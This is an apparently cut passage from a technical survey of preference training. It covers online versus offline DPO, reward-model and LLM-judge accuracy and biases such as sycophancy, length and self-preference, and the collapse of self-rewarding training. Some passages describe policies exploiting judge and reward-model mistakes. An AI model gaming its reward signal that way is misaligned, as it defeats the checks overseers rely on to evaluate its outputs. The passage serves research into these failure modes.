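Responses from another model can also be a poor match for the model being trained. When *CroCo* trained EuroLLM-9B on responses from Aya-3B, the gains over the baseline were at most 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative. Training EuroLLM-9B on its own responses worked much better. Aya-3B's responses were not simply too poor to learn from, because Aya-3B also did well when it trained on them.

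In the Danish experiment described earlier, however, online DPO did worse than DPO on a stored set of the model's own responses. A model may therefore benefit from training on its own responses even when continually refreshing them does not help.

### Why should sampling help at all?

Tang and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy is important in itself. This is puzzling because the online policies had no extra human judgments. The smaller preference model learned only from the original labels, so using it to label more responses cannot reveal anything more about what people prefer. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, the general result that processing data cannot add information about its source.

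Swamy and colleagues made the puzzle precise by generalising the equivalence behind DPO's derivation. They proved that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policies if the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can express the same set of reward functions, the policy can represent the optimum, and optimisation is perfect. The result holds for any number of labels and any coverage. But if the labels never compare the email containing the invented illness with another response, several policies may be optimal, and the theorem does not determine which one each method will find in practice.

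Swamy and colleagues tried to reproduce these conditions with Pythia models and Reddit summaries. The reward model and the policy started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same human labels. The only architectural difference was one extra layer in the reward model. Offline and online training both used the DPO loss. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model chose the best and worst as a pair.

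Online training still beat offline training by 10 to 12 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap was about the same with smaller fractions of the labels. An online round also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new labels. The reward model had therefore learned something from the labels that the offline policy had not.

The team then considered several explanations.

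| Possible explanation | Evidence that it is not the whole answer |
|---|---|
| Online training keeps the policy closer to the reference model | Both methods had the same penalty, and in earlier work, adding a KL penalty to DPO did not close the gap |
| Extra responses make the optimum easier to find | Nearly tripling the online training data with new prompts barely raised the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | An online round still improved the offline policy when every labelled summary came from the starting model |
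| Reward models generalise better to new responses | They do, but they also rank familiar kinds of responses better, and this does not explain why |

In the test with summaries from the starting model, one online round from that model did only about as well as offline DPO. Both methods trained on the same model's summaries, so the reward model mostly relabelled pairs that already had labels. The ordinary dataset contained summaries from a mixture of other models, which suggests that part of the original gap came from which models wrote the summaries.

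### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the *generation-verification gap*, which is how much easier it is to judge a response than to produce a good one. If the rule for judging is simple, a reward model can learn it from relatively few labels. Training against that reward model then limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple rules. Offline DPO searches over all the policies the model can express, including many that fit the same labels but correspond to complicated rules.

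This is consistent with DPO's derivation, which turns every policy into a reward function, because a policy chooses one token at a time and the value of each token depends on what is likely to follow. Suppose β is 1 and an email to the professor earns a reward of 1 if it proposes a new date and 0 otherwise. The reference model proposes a date 50% of the time after the opening "I'm sorry" and 10% of the time after "Regarding".

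A reward model only has to notice whether the finished email contains a date. The optimal policy has to change the probabilities of the openings too, although neither contains a date. It multiplies the reference probability of each opening by a factor proportional to the average of exp(reward) over its possible continuations:

"I'm sorry": 0.5 × e¹ + 0.5 × e⁰ = 1.86

"Regarding": 0.1 × e¹ + 0.9 × e⁰ = 1.17

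The odds of "I'm sorry" against "Regarding" therefore rise by a factor of about 1.6. The policy has to learn similar adjustments for every token in the email, which depend on the reference model's tendencies as well as the rule about dates.

Some evidence supports this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, so judging summaries does not seem to require a large model. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that online training would lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, and they tested this prediction in two ways.

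In one test, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. An online round raised the win rate by only about one point. The other test rewarded ordinary summaries according to ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary they reproduce in the same order. A judge who knew the human summary could copy it, so judging and writing are about equally hard. An online round produced no improvement, but another offline pass raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

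Both results match the prediction, but they also have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so the starting model is more likely to have covered the good ones already. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was not given the human summary, so it may have been inaccurate. Swamy and colleagues say only that their hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it.

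### Better responses can improve the next round

Kim and colleagues explain the advantage through changes in coverage, which they call the *coverage improvement principle*. Suppose the starting policy gives the best email to the professor a probability of 1 in 1,000. A batch of 1,000 responses will contain about one such email, which provides only a little information about it. If that is enough to raise the probability to 1 in 10, the next batch will contain about 100. Offline training would need about 100,000 responses from the starting policy to include as many.

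Their theorem measures error by the distance between the policy's parameters and those of the optimal policy. Let R bound the possible starting distance, ε be the error that developers will accept, and C measure how poorly policies within distance R may cover the optimal one. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the results are as follows:

- In the worst case, offline training needs about C/ε² labelled pairs.
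- Online training needs about log(R/ε) rounds, each with a batch as large as the greater of C and R²/ε².

With C at 1,000, R at 5 and ε at 0.1, offline training needs about 100,000 pairs, while online training needs about 10,000, split into four rounds of 2,500. These estimates illustrate scaling but don't predict how many pairs a real run would need, because they leave out constants that can be large. Online training still needs at least C pairs in its first batch because it starts from a policy with poor coverage.

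The theory also suggests that occasional refreshing works so well because each batch only has to be large enough to move the policy to a region with better coverage. Kim and colleagues prove that two rounds can be enough if half of each batch comes from a fixed set of pairs chosen to be especially informative. Constructing that set for a real language model would be much harder than in their simplified setting, where a policy's preferences are linear in a known list of features.

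An important assumption is that the judge labels every new batch exactly according to people's true preferences. Each round then adds information, so the data-processing inequality argument does not apply. If the judge is a frozen reward model, the policy instead moves towards outputs that the model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* raises a similar concern about weak annotators and suggests that online training may need a judge that developers keep updating as the policy changes.

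### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

The equivalence between RLHF and DPO also fails when either the reward model or the policy cannot represent what it needs to learn. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows which method performs better in each case, assuming unlimited labels and perfect optimisation.

| | Policy can represent the optimum | Policy cannot represent the optimum |
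|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | RLHF and DPO tie | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, online or offline |
| Reward model cannot represent the true reward | DPO does at least as well as RLHF | Either can win |

Gopalan and colleagues' example, in which DPO lowered the probability of the best response, belongs in the top right cell. Sampling new responses from the current model does not necessarily help there. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO reaches the same inferior policy as offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring online DPO closer to the RLHF objective.

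In the bottom right cell, where neither the reward model nor the policy can fit every comparison, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well if the two models can express the same rewards, and online DPO can beat both. The best compromise depends on which responses the training data emphasise, and online DPO can focus on those the current policy writes. RLHF trains its reward model before the policy starts to change, so the reward model can't focus on the responses the policy later writes.

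Small experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) were consistent with the table. The team restricted the policy by freezing half of its layers, or the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was restricted. It did worse when only the reward model was restricted, and also when both were, probably because the reward model was weaker than the policy.

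Shi and colleagues also show that a reward model can need fewer labels than DPO even when both models can represent their targets. They analyze a simplified task with two-token responses, where the reward depends on k of d possible features. After n comparisons, the reward model's error is at most about k × log(d)/n, while DPO's is about d/n. With 4,096 features, of which 10 matter, the reward model's bound is about 50 times smaller.

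This supports the idea that judging is easier to learn, but the advantage may be smaller in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a reward model in which 4% to 8% of the features were enough. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, the ratio falls to about 2.4. The bound also assumes a method that searches for a small set of relevant features, which would be very slow with thousands of features. They prove only a weaker guarantee for a practical alternative. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 labelled pairs, ordinary reward models ranked responses better than DPO's implicit reward, particularly with fewer labels.

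### Which explanation fits which experiment?

The generation-verification gap and coverage improvement apply to different comparisons. In the experiments of Swamy and colleagues, the offline policy learned directly from the original labels, while the online policy learned from a reward model fitted to them, so it matters whether a reward model is easier to learn than a policy. In the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, the same reward model or answer checker judged the responses for both offline and online DPO, so the generation-verification gap does not directly explain the online policy's advantage. Coverage improvement does, because the fixed judge could assess responses that the starting model would rarely have written.

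The experiments of Tang and colleagues may involve both effects. Their online policies learned from a preference model that ranked responses more accurately than the offline policies did, and they also trained on new responses. But the shuffled pairs came from the same online run and had the same labels, so neither a more accurate preference model nor greater overall variety can explain why their order mattered. Coverage improvement explains how later responses become more useful, but it gives no clear reason why a policy should fail to learn from the same responses in a different order.

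Researchers also disagree about what more labels would do. Swamy and colleagues expect the online advantage to disappear with enough labels, because the data would eventually determine the optimal policy directly. Shi and colleagues show that RLHF can keep its advantage even with unlimited labels if the policy model cannot represent that optimal policy. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the gap narrowed slowly as models grew, which fits the second view, but larger models may also learn more from the same labels. Researchers would have to vary the number of labels and the size of the policy model independently to separate these explanations.

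## How accurate are reward models and self-judging models?

Real judges are less accurate than the perfect judge that the theory of coverage improvement assumes, and the gap is hard to measure because people disagree about which response is better in many pairs.

### How often do people agree?

For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared the same 120 pairs of answers. The researchers left out one annotator, who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. The remaining five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In 63% of disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner.

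*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Two annotators gave the same label to 66.5% of 400 pairs, with ties allowed. Chance alone would produce about 35% agreement, so they achieved (0.665 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or 48%, of the possible improvement over chance, a measure called Cohen's kappa. The team had excluded another annotator, so agreement among everyone they hired was lower.

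Disagreement between annotators limits how often a judge can match one of them. Suppose two people agree on 81% of pairs and nobody calls a tie. If each person picks the more popular answer with the same probability q on every pair, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which makes q about 0.89. A judge that always picks the more popular answer then matches a single annotator 89% of the time. But if everyone agrees on 62% of the pairs and splits evenly on the rest, two people still agree 81% of the time, and the best judge matches a single annotator 81% of the time. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore between 81% and 89%.

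Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, cite MT-Bench results in which people agreed with each other on 81–82% of pairs and with GPT-4 on 80–85%. The self-rewarding model of 2024 agreed with human rankings at a similar rate. Because these models already agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, agreement scores leave little room to measure further improvement.

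They also don't show that a judge is as good as a person, especially if the test labels combine several people's votes. Suppose each annotator picks the more popular answer 90% of the time. Two annotators agree on 82% of pairs, but a majority vote of three picks the more popular answer 97% of the time. A judge exactly as good as one annotator matches that vote on 88% of pairs, so it appears six points better than a person. A fair test would also measure how often one person matches the majority vote. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) introduced a matched human baseline and controlled for how the test items were selected, and found that people did better than the judges overall on all three benchmarks.

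*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer are wrong, compared with 39% in HH-RLHF, another widely used set of human preferences. At that 39% error rate, a perfect reward model would score only 61%. Such estimates assume that each pair has a correct label. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes answer without having a preference, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) shows that results for individual items depend on which group of people supplied the labels.

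People and models agree more often on concrete questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked whether responses broke a specific rule. A language model gave the same verdict 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, close to the agreement among the six people.

### Reward model benchmarks

RewardBench 2, a current benchmark for reward models, has 1,865 test items. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), most of them involve picking the best of four responses, so guessing would score about 25%. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leaderboard's top model at the time, and found an average accuracy of 70.1%. To pick the best response, a model has to rank it above the three others, so if those comparisons were independent, 70% would correspond to about 89% accuracy on each pair (0.89³ ≈ 0.70).

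Accuracy is lower on real users' votes. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs for which a person had picked a clear winner. A public model predicted the winner 71% of the time for mathematics, 60% for general requests and 57% for coding, which is only slightly better than guessing. A proprietary model scored 88%, 74% and 74%.

High accuracy in a reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites a 2025 study of reward models in 49 real-world scenarios, which found that accuracy on preference pairs correlated only weakly with the quality of alignment. One likely reason is that accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but not whether its mistakes follow a pattern that a policy could exploit.

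Few studies compare reward models with prompted judges on the same human ratings. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained small reward models on 1,920 human-rated pieces of writing feedback. On a separate set of human ratings, the reward models' scores correlated at 0.43 with people's ratings of overall constructiveness, compared with 0.38 for a group of prompted language models. The difference is small, and the reward models had the advantage of training on human ratings for the same task.

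### Five biases in reward models

Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models for biases by changing a feature that should not determine which answer wins. They tested length on school mathematics problems, comparing an incorrect solution first with a correct one of about 170 words, then with that correct solution expanded to about 480 words.

| Bias | What the team varied | Result | Effect of a simple correction |
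|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Length of a correct solution | An older model favoured long solutions, and several newer ones penalised them | Reduced |
| Overconfidence | Whether an answer began with "I'm not entirely sure" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged | Reduced in all five models |
| Answer position | Where the correct option appeared in a list | Results varied by 2% to 28% across positions | Reduced in three models |
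| Sycophancy | Whether the user suggested a wrong answer | Models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, on questions they otherwise got right | No reduction without other costs |
| Model style | How typical the text was of a particular language model | Correlations with reward averaged about 0.1, and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models | Resistant |

The newer models sometimes chose a short incorrect solution over a long correct one. This penalty for long solutions seems to be an overcorrection, because developers had curated the models' training data to remove the preference for length.

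The correction changes the reward model's internal representation of a response, the list of numbers from which the final layer computes the score. To correct for overconfidence, the team averaged the representations of hedged answers and subtracted the average for the same answers without hedging. This gave a direction that represents hedging, which they removed from every response's representation before it reached the final layer. If a response lies 2 units along the direction and the final layer deducts 0.5 per unit, removing the direction raises the score by 1.

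Removing a bias this way works when one direction captures the bias and little else. Agreement with the user is harder to remove because users are often right. One reward model favoured the user's answer 99.6% of the time when the answer was correct and 58% of the time when it was wrong. A correction that makes the model favour users' wrong answers less often also tends to make it favour their correct answers less often.

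Removing the first three biases together lowered the average RewardBench 2 accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%. These biases therefore barely affect the benchmark score, and two reward models with the same score could train very different policies. When the models picked the best of 64 responses to general requests, removing the length bias improved the length-corrected win rate for four of the five models.

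### Language models as judges

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad et al., 2026) compared the judgments of 12 language models with those of human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The models and annotators picked a winner or called a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human label 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.0% for a baseline that always gave the most common human label for each language and criterion. The baseline did so well because people often called ties, including on 95% of safety comparisons, while the models called them much less often. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

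The order of the responses also affects verdicts. In the same study, only 64.8% of verdicts on average stayed the same when the order was swapped, although the figure was about 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Awuni and colleagues tested judges from four families of open models and found that they picked a different winner after a swap in 55.4% of cases.

Gemma 2 changed its choice 78.8% of the time when the two responses were swapped. Random error cannot explain this, because a judge that picks the response it prefers with probability p each time changes its choice with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first response 88% of the time would change its choice about as often as Gemma 2 did. Running both orders and counting a reversal as a tie removes the bias, but it discards most of Gemma 2's verdicts. Yuan and colleagues'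 self-rewarding model avoids order bias by scoring one response at a time.

Developers can try to make a judge more accurate by adjusting its instructions until its scores match people's, but the improvement may not carry over to new cases. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories, it matched the human experts' scores exactly on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, which included those 15, it matched on 51.9%, which implies about 41% on the other 39.

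Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because the source of the labels also changed. People scored the first 15 directories, and a language model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. Four rewrites of the scoring rubric brought no improvement. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 23 directories to 28, but asking for reasons didn't reliably help the judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested.

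### How researchers measure self-preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own responses more highly than they deserve. How often a model picks its own responses doesn't measure this because, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a model that is much better than its rival could pick its own response every time and be right.

Tasks with known answers can show whether a model's preference for its own answers is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, and that much of this preference was justified because their answers were correct more often. But when stronger models were wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to favour their own answer. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

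Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers compare the judge with other judges. Awuni and colleagues had models from four families judge responses from all four. No model judged its own responses, so the study measured each judge's preference for its own family. By this measure, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased, since it gave Qwen responses 62.0% of the available wins and responses from the other families an average of 46.0%. The Yi judge looks fair, with 49.7% for Yi responses and an average of 50.1% for the others.

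But Qwen's responses were better. The other three judges gave them 54.4% of the wins, compared with 42.1% for Yi's. Relative to those figures, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points. By the same measure, Llama favoured its own family by 3.4 points and Gemma by 8.4.

Other studies use different baselines, and their results are mixed.

| Study | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Awuni and colleagues | Judges from other families, rating the same family's responses | Positive for all four families |
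| Mikhailov and colleagues | Human labels and six unrelated judges | Positive for 9 of 12 combinations of a judge and a related model (5.2 to 11.0 points), negative for 3 |
| Yang and colleagues | The judge's choices between other models' responses of similar quality | Positive for 8 of 20 models, negative for 9, near zero for 3 |

Mikhailov and colleagues calculate how much more often a judge prefers its own responses than human labelers do, then subtract the same difference for unrelated judges. If both differences are calculated on the same pairs, the human labels cancel. Suppose people choose a model's responses 60% of the time, the model also chooses them 60% of the time, and the unrelated judges choose them 52% of the time. The model's measured self-preference is then 8 points, even though it chooses its own responses exactly as often as people do.

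Only two of the 12 combinations involve a model judging its own responses, the case that matters most for self-rewarding training. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points, while Llama 3.3 70B rated its own 3.2 points lower.

In the study by Yang and colleagues, each of the 20 models compared one of its own responses with another model's response of about the same quality, in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own response both times in 74.1% of pairs. When neither response was its own, it picked a designated one both times in 43.4% of pairs. Its self-preference was the difference, 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preference, at −22.9 points. Llama 3.3 70B's was negative here too.

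These results depend on two other language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ratings determined which responses counted as equal in quality. If these two overrate a model's writing, its responses will be paired with slightly better ones. That model could then look biased against itself even though it judged correctly.

Hiding the names of the models does little to prevent self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. The judges may favour text that resembles their own. Awuni and colleagues found that each token of a same-family response was, on average, about twice as probable to the judge as a token of another family's response. Adjusting for this difference reduced the same-family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that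 the difference caused the effect. On coding tasks, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even among the responses most predictable to the judges.

The cause of self-preference matters for self-rewarding training, in which a model compares only its own responses. If the model adds half a point to the score of everything it writes, its ranking of four emails to the professor stays the same. If it adds more to emails that are more predictable to it, the most typical email may outscore a better one. Most studies of self-preference compare responses from different models, so they do not directly measure how the bias affects a model's ranking of its own responses.

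### Random and systematic errors

Two judges can make the same number of mistakes but affect training very differently. Suppose two judges compare short emails with long ones. The first picks the email people prefer, but reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. The second picks the long email in 20% of comparisons regardless of content, and the email people prefer in the rest.

| People who prefer the short email | Verdicts for the short email, random errors | Verdicts for the short email, tilt towards length |
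|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 56% | 48% |
| 70% | 62% | 56% |

Random errors bring every result closer to 50% but never change which email wins. They shrink the margin to 60% of its true size, so detecting the preference with the same confidence takes about 2.8 times as many labels. The tilt toward long emails makes the long email win even when 60% of people prefer the short one, and more labels only increase confidence in that wrong result. Yet the tilt changes fewer verdicts than the random errors do, 10% compared with 20% when people are evenly divided.

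Training can magnify the difference. Suppose a reward model fits these verdicts exactly, β is 0.1, and the reference model writes both emails equally often. If people are evenly divided, the best policy under random errors still writes them equally often. Under the tilt, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so the best policy writes the long email about 58 times as often as the short one. If 60% of people prefer the short email, the best policy under random errors writes it 11 times as often as the long one, while the best policy under the tilt writes the long email about twice as often as the short one.

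Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate a good deal of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80.4% on the original RewardBench after researchers replaced a quarter of its training labels with random ones, 75.7% after they replaced half, and 53.2% after they replaced all of them. A random label is right about half the time by chance, so replacing half the labels makes roughly a quarter of them wrong. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found that reversing labels barely affected accuracy until the share reversed passed a certain level. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of their 300,000 labels, more comparisons still improved the result at roughly the rate their theory predicts.

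The judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested favoured longer responses more than people did, choosing them in 64.9% of comparisons against 60.2% for people. For overall quality, the judges and people differed by 0.2 points when the responses were of similar length. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favoured it 9.1 points more often than people did. Wahi describes a bias towards leniency, citing a program that never released the memory it used, which a judge scored 4 out of 5 for robustness and a human expert scored 1.

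Combining judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The five best judges in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues all gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on less than 1%. A majority vote of the five was slightly less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, because only one person labelled each pair. In 57% of the shared errors, the judges all chose the same winner where that person had called a tie.

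## Why do the gains from self-generated feedback level off or reverse?

A frozen judge keeps the same faults throughout training, but in self-rewarding training each update to the policy also changes the judge. Errors in one round's judgments can therefore affect the next round's. Some models trained this way have improved steadily, while others improved for a round or two and then got worse.

### What can a model learn from itself?

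A model that scores its own samples receives no new information about the world. By the data-processing inequality, any information that later improves it must already have been in its weights, the prompts or the judging instructions. The model can still improve, because its usual responses may not make the best use of what it has learned.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of improvement *sharpening*, meaning any process that moves a model towards responses to which it gives a higher score, or self-reward. Sharpening helps if responses with a high self-reward tend to be good and the model has trouble producing them directly.

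Suppose a model opens its email to the professor with "I'm sorry" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among three continuations, so each of those emails has a probability of 20%. The other 40% of the time, it opens with "Regarding" and always writes the same email. That email is the most probable one, but picking the most likely token at each step starts with "I'm sorry" and never finds it. Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen when the most probable response has a probability of one half or less. Above one half, picking the most likely token at each step always finds that response. Training that raises the "Regarding" email's probability above one half therefore changes what the model writes, which is a gain if that email is also the best one.

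### Rewards from confidence and from voting

Some self-rewards need no judging prompt. A *confidence reward* is higher when the model is surer of what it wrote. For a response of L tokens, one version is the average log-probability of the tokens:

confidence reward(y) = (1/L) × Σ log policy(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

A *voting reward* suits problems with a short final answer. The policy writes N solutions to the same problem, and the most common answer stands in for the correct one:

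voting reward(y) = 1 if y gives the most common answer among the N solutions, otherwise 0

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, uses the voting reward to train a model on the test problems themselves, without their answers.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a problem 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote. If β is 1, the best policy for this reward multiplies the wrong answer's probability by e, or about 2.72, and rescales:

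0.6 × e / (0.6 × e + 0.4) = 0.80

If the next round uses this policy as its reference model, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 92%, and a third round with the reference reset again raises it to 97%. If every round instead used the original model as its reference, the best policy would still give the wrong answer 80% of the time.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that with resetting, the winning answer's probability approaches 1, as long as the same answer keeps winning. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally come from known answers.) They trained a model separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. Each winning answer started with 7% to 15% of the samples and had more than 98% after 50 steps.

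The same process can raise accuracy across a set of problems. Suppose each of ten problems has one right and one wrong answer, and the model answers correctly 60% of the time on seven of them and 40% of the time on the other three. Its average accuracy starts at 54%. Two rounds raise it to 67%, and further rounds bring it closer to 70%, as the model comes to give the right answer every time on the seven problems and the wrong answer every time on the three. A majority vote among the untrained model's samples would already have scored 70%. Training lets the model reach that score with one sample per problem, and then the gain levels off.

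### Why accuracy can fall again

He et al. found that accuracy can fall as well as level off. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three sets of contest problems, training with the voting reward at first matched or beat training with the true answers. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising.

They also tested four confidence rewards, and performance rose and then fell with all five rewards. Rewarding the total probability of a response made the answers very short, since every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards that averaged confidence over tokens led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with the voting reward and *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform.

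Tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples mostly changed when the decline began. With the most stable settings, the model lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. The starting model made a larger difference. With the voting reward, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by about step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a fine-tuned relative of Qwen2.5-1.5B, more than 80% of the rewards still matched the true answers at the end of the run. He and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable, but this run doesn't show it, and a longer run would be needed to find out whether this model eventually collapses.

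Among seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with known answers. The team therefore proposes using a short run with the voting reward to choose a starting model. The short run used less than a fifth of the tokens that full training did.

The theorem about voting does not explain why accuracy falls, because if each problem keeps its first winning answer, accuracy in the ten-problem example should stay near 70%. Accuracy falls only if right answers that were winning start to lose, which can happen because an update on one problem also changes the model's answers to others. When the team trained on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward, the model's most likely answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. But training on a problem whose most likely answer was wrong could correct the model's answers to two problems outside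 the training set. Such side effects can presumably also turn right answers into wrong ones.

Stability also depended on dataset size. Over 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that training on many problems changes the model generally, rather than only locally as with a few. The KL divergence from the starting model reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits their suggestion, but both values are small and were measured only on the training problems.

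Training on just 32 problems, with almost every vote wrong, still improved the model's scores on two contests. The model can't have learned correct solutions from those votes. It may have learned something simpler, such as how to present a final answer. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues explains the early gains from confidence rewards in the same way. TTRL is usually run on small sets of problems, which may be why it has often looked safe. The team saw accuracy rise and then hold steady on the 40 problems of one contest.

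### Tasks that are easier to check

One form of self-generated feedback kept improving a model on the Countdown task, which is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. Checking an expression takes only arithmetic, so it is easier than searching for one. He and colleagues had the model write solutions to 4,000 such problems and then judge, with a separate prompt, whether each was correct.

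The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the judge, but they recovered and the share of correct solutions kept rising. Training with a confidence reward did much worse. The accuracy of an instruction-trained Qwen3-1.7B rose from just above 60% to more than 80%. Training this model worked with both judging prompts tested, but training the base model worked with only one.

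He and colleagues call this an external reward because arithmetic does not depend on what the model believes. But the model still made the judgments, so the result shows that self-judging can work when the check is easy enough for the model to do reliably. The experiment covered only one task and two small models.

Their study leaves out general self-rewarding with a judging prompt, such as Yuan and colleagues' method, and the proof about voting does not apply to it.

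### Can exploration prevent the collapse?

Exploration here means any term in the reward or the loss that pushes the policy to spread its probability over several answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) worked out how strong this term must be. In their analysis of a single problem, the policy always collapses onto one answer if the term is weak and always stays spread out if it is strong. At some intermediate strengths, the outcome depends on how concentrated the policy is at the start, so a weaker term can prevent collapse early in training than later.

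Where the term enters the calculation also matters. GRPO usually divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses to the same prompt. If developers add a bonus for rare answers before this division, its weight must exceed 1/log(G − 1), where G is the number of responses in the group, or about 0.37 for 16 responses. The same bonus needs a weight two to three times as large if they add it after the division.

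Exploration that treats all answers alike cannot change which one is most likely. In the example with a 60% wrong answer, it can only keep the right answer from almost disappearing. That is still useful if something else will choose among the samples later. Without exploration, ten rounds of voting would cut the right answer's probability from 40% to about 0.003%, and only about one in a thousand batches of 32 samples would contain it.

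Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers to TTRL and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The bonus prevented collapse and raised the share of problems for which at least one of 32 samples was right, but the accuracy of a single sample was lower than with TTRL alone.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Fu and colleagues' theorem, in which the effect of a poor start fades exponentially over the rounds, is compatible with these results because it concerns only how much probability the model gives to its own top response. Its reward, the log-probability of the whole response, is a confidence reward. With β at 1 and the reference reset each round, each round squares the odds between any two responses, so the wrong answer that began at 60% rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. This is success under the theorem. A "poor start" likewise means that the probability is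 thinly spread, so a model that gives a wrong answer 60% of the time has a good start.

The guarantee is an upper limit on the share of prompts for which the top response still has a probability of 1 − δ or less after T rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here n is the number of pairs per round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. κ is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability that the starting model assigns to its top response. The constant c is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its top response on any prompt in any round.

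The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while the first stays constant. Because c also covers the starting model, κ is at most 1/c, so the second term is never larger than the first. With c at 0.01, κ at 100 and n at 10,000, the bracket is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and never falls below 10. More rounds can therefore at most halve the limit. The proof also assumes that c stays above zero throughout, so it does not cover a model that loses confidence in its top response.

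He et al. and Fu et al. thus describe much the same process, in which the model becomes more confident in the responses it already favours. Whether this counts as convergence or collapse depends on whether those responses were right.

### Plateaus and declines with a prompted judge

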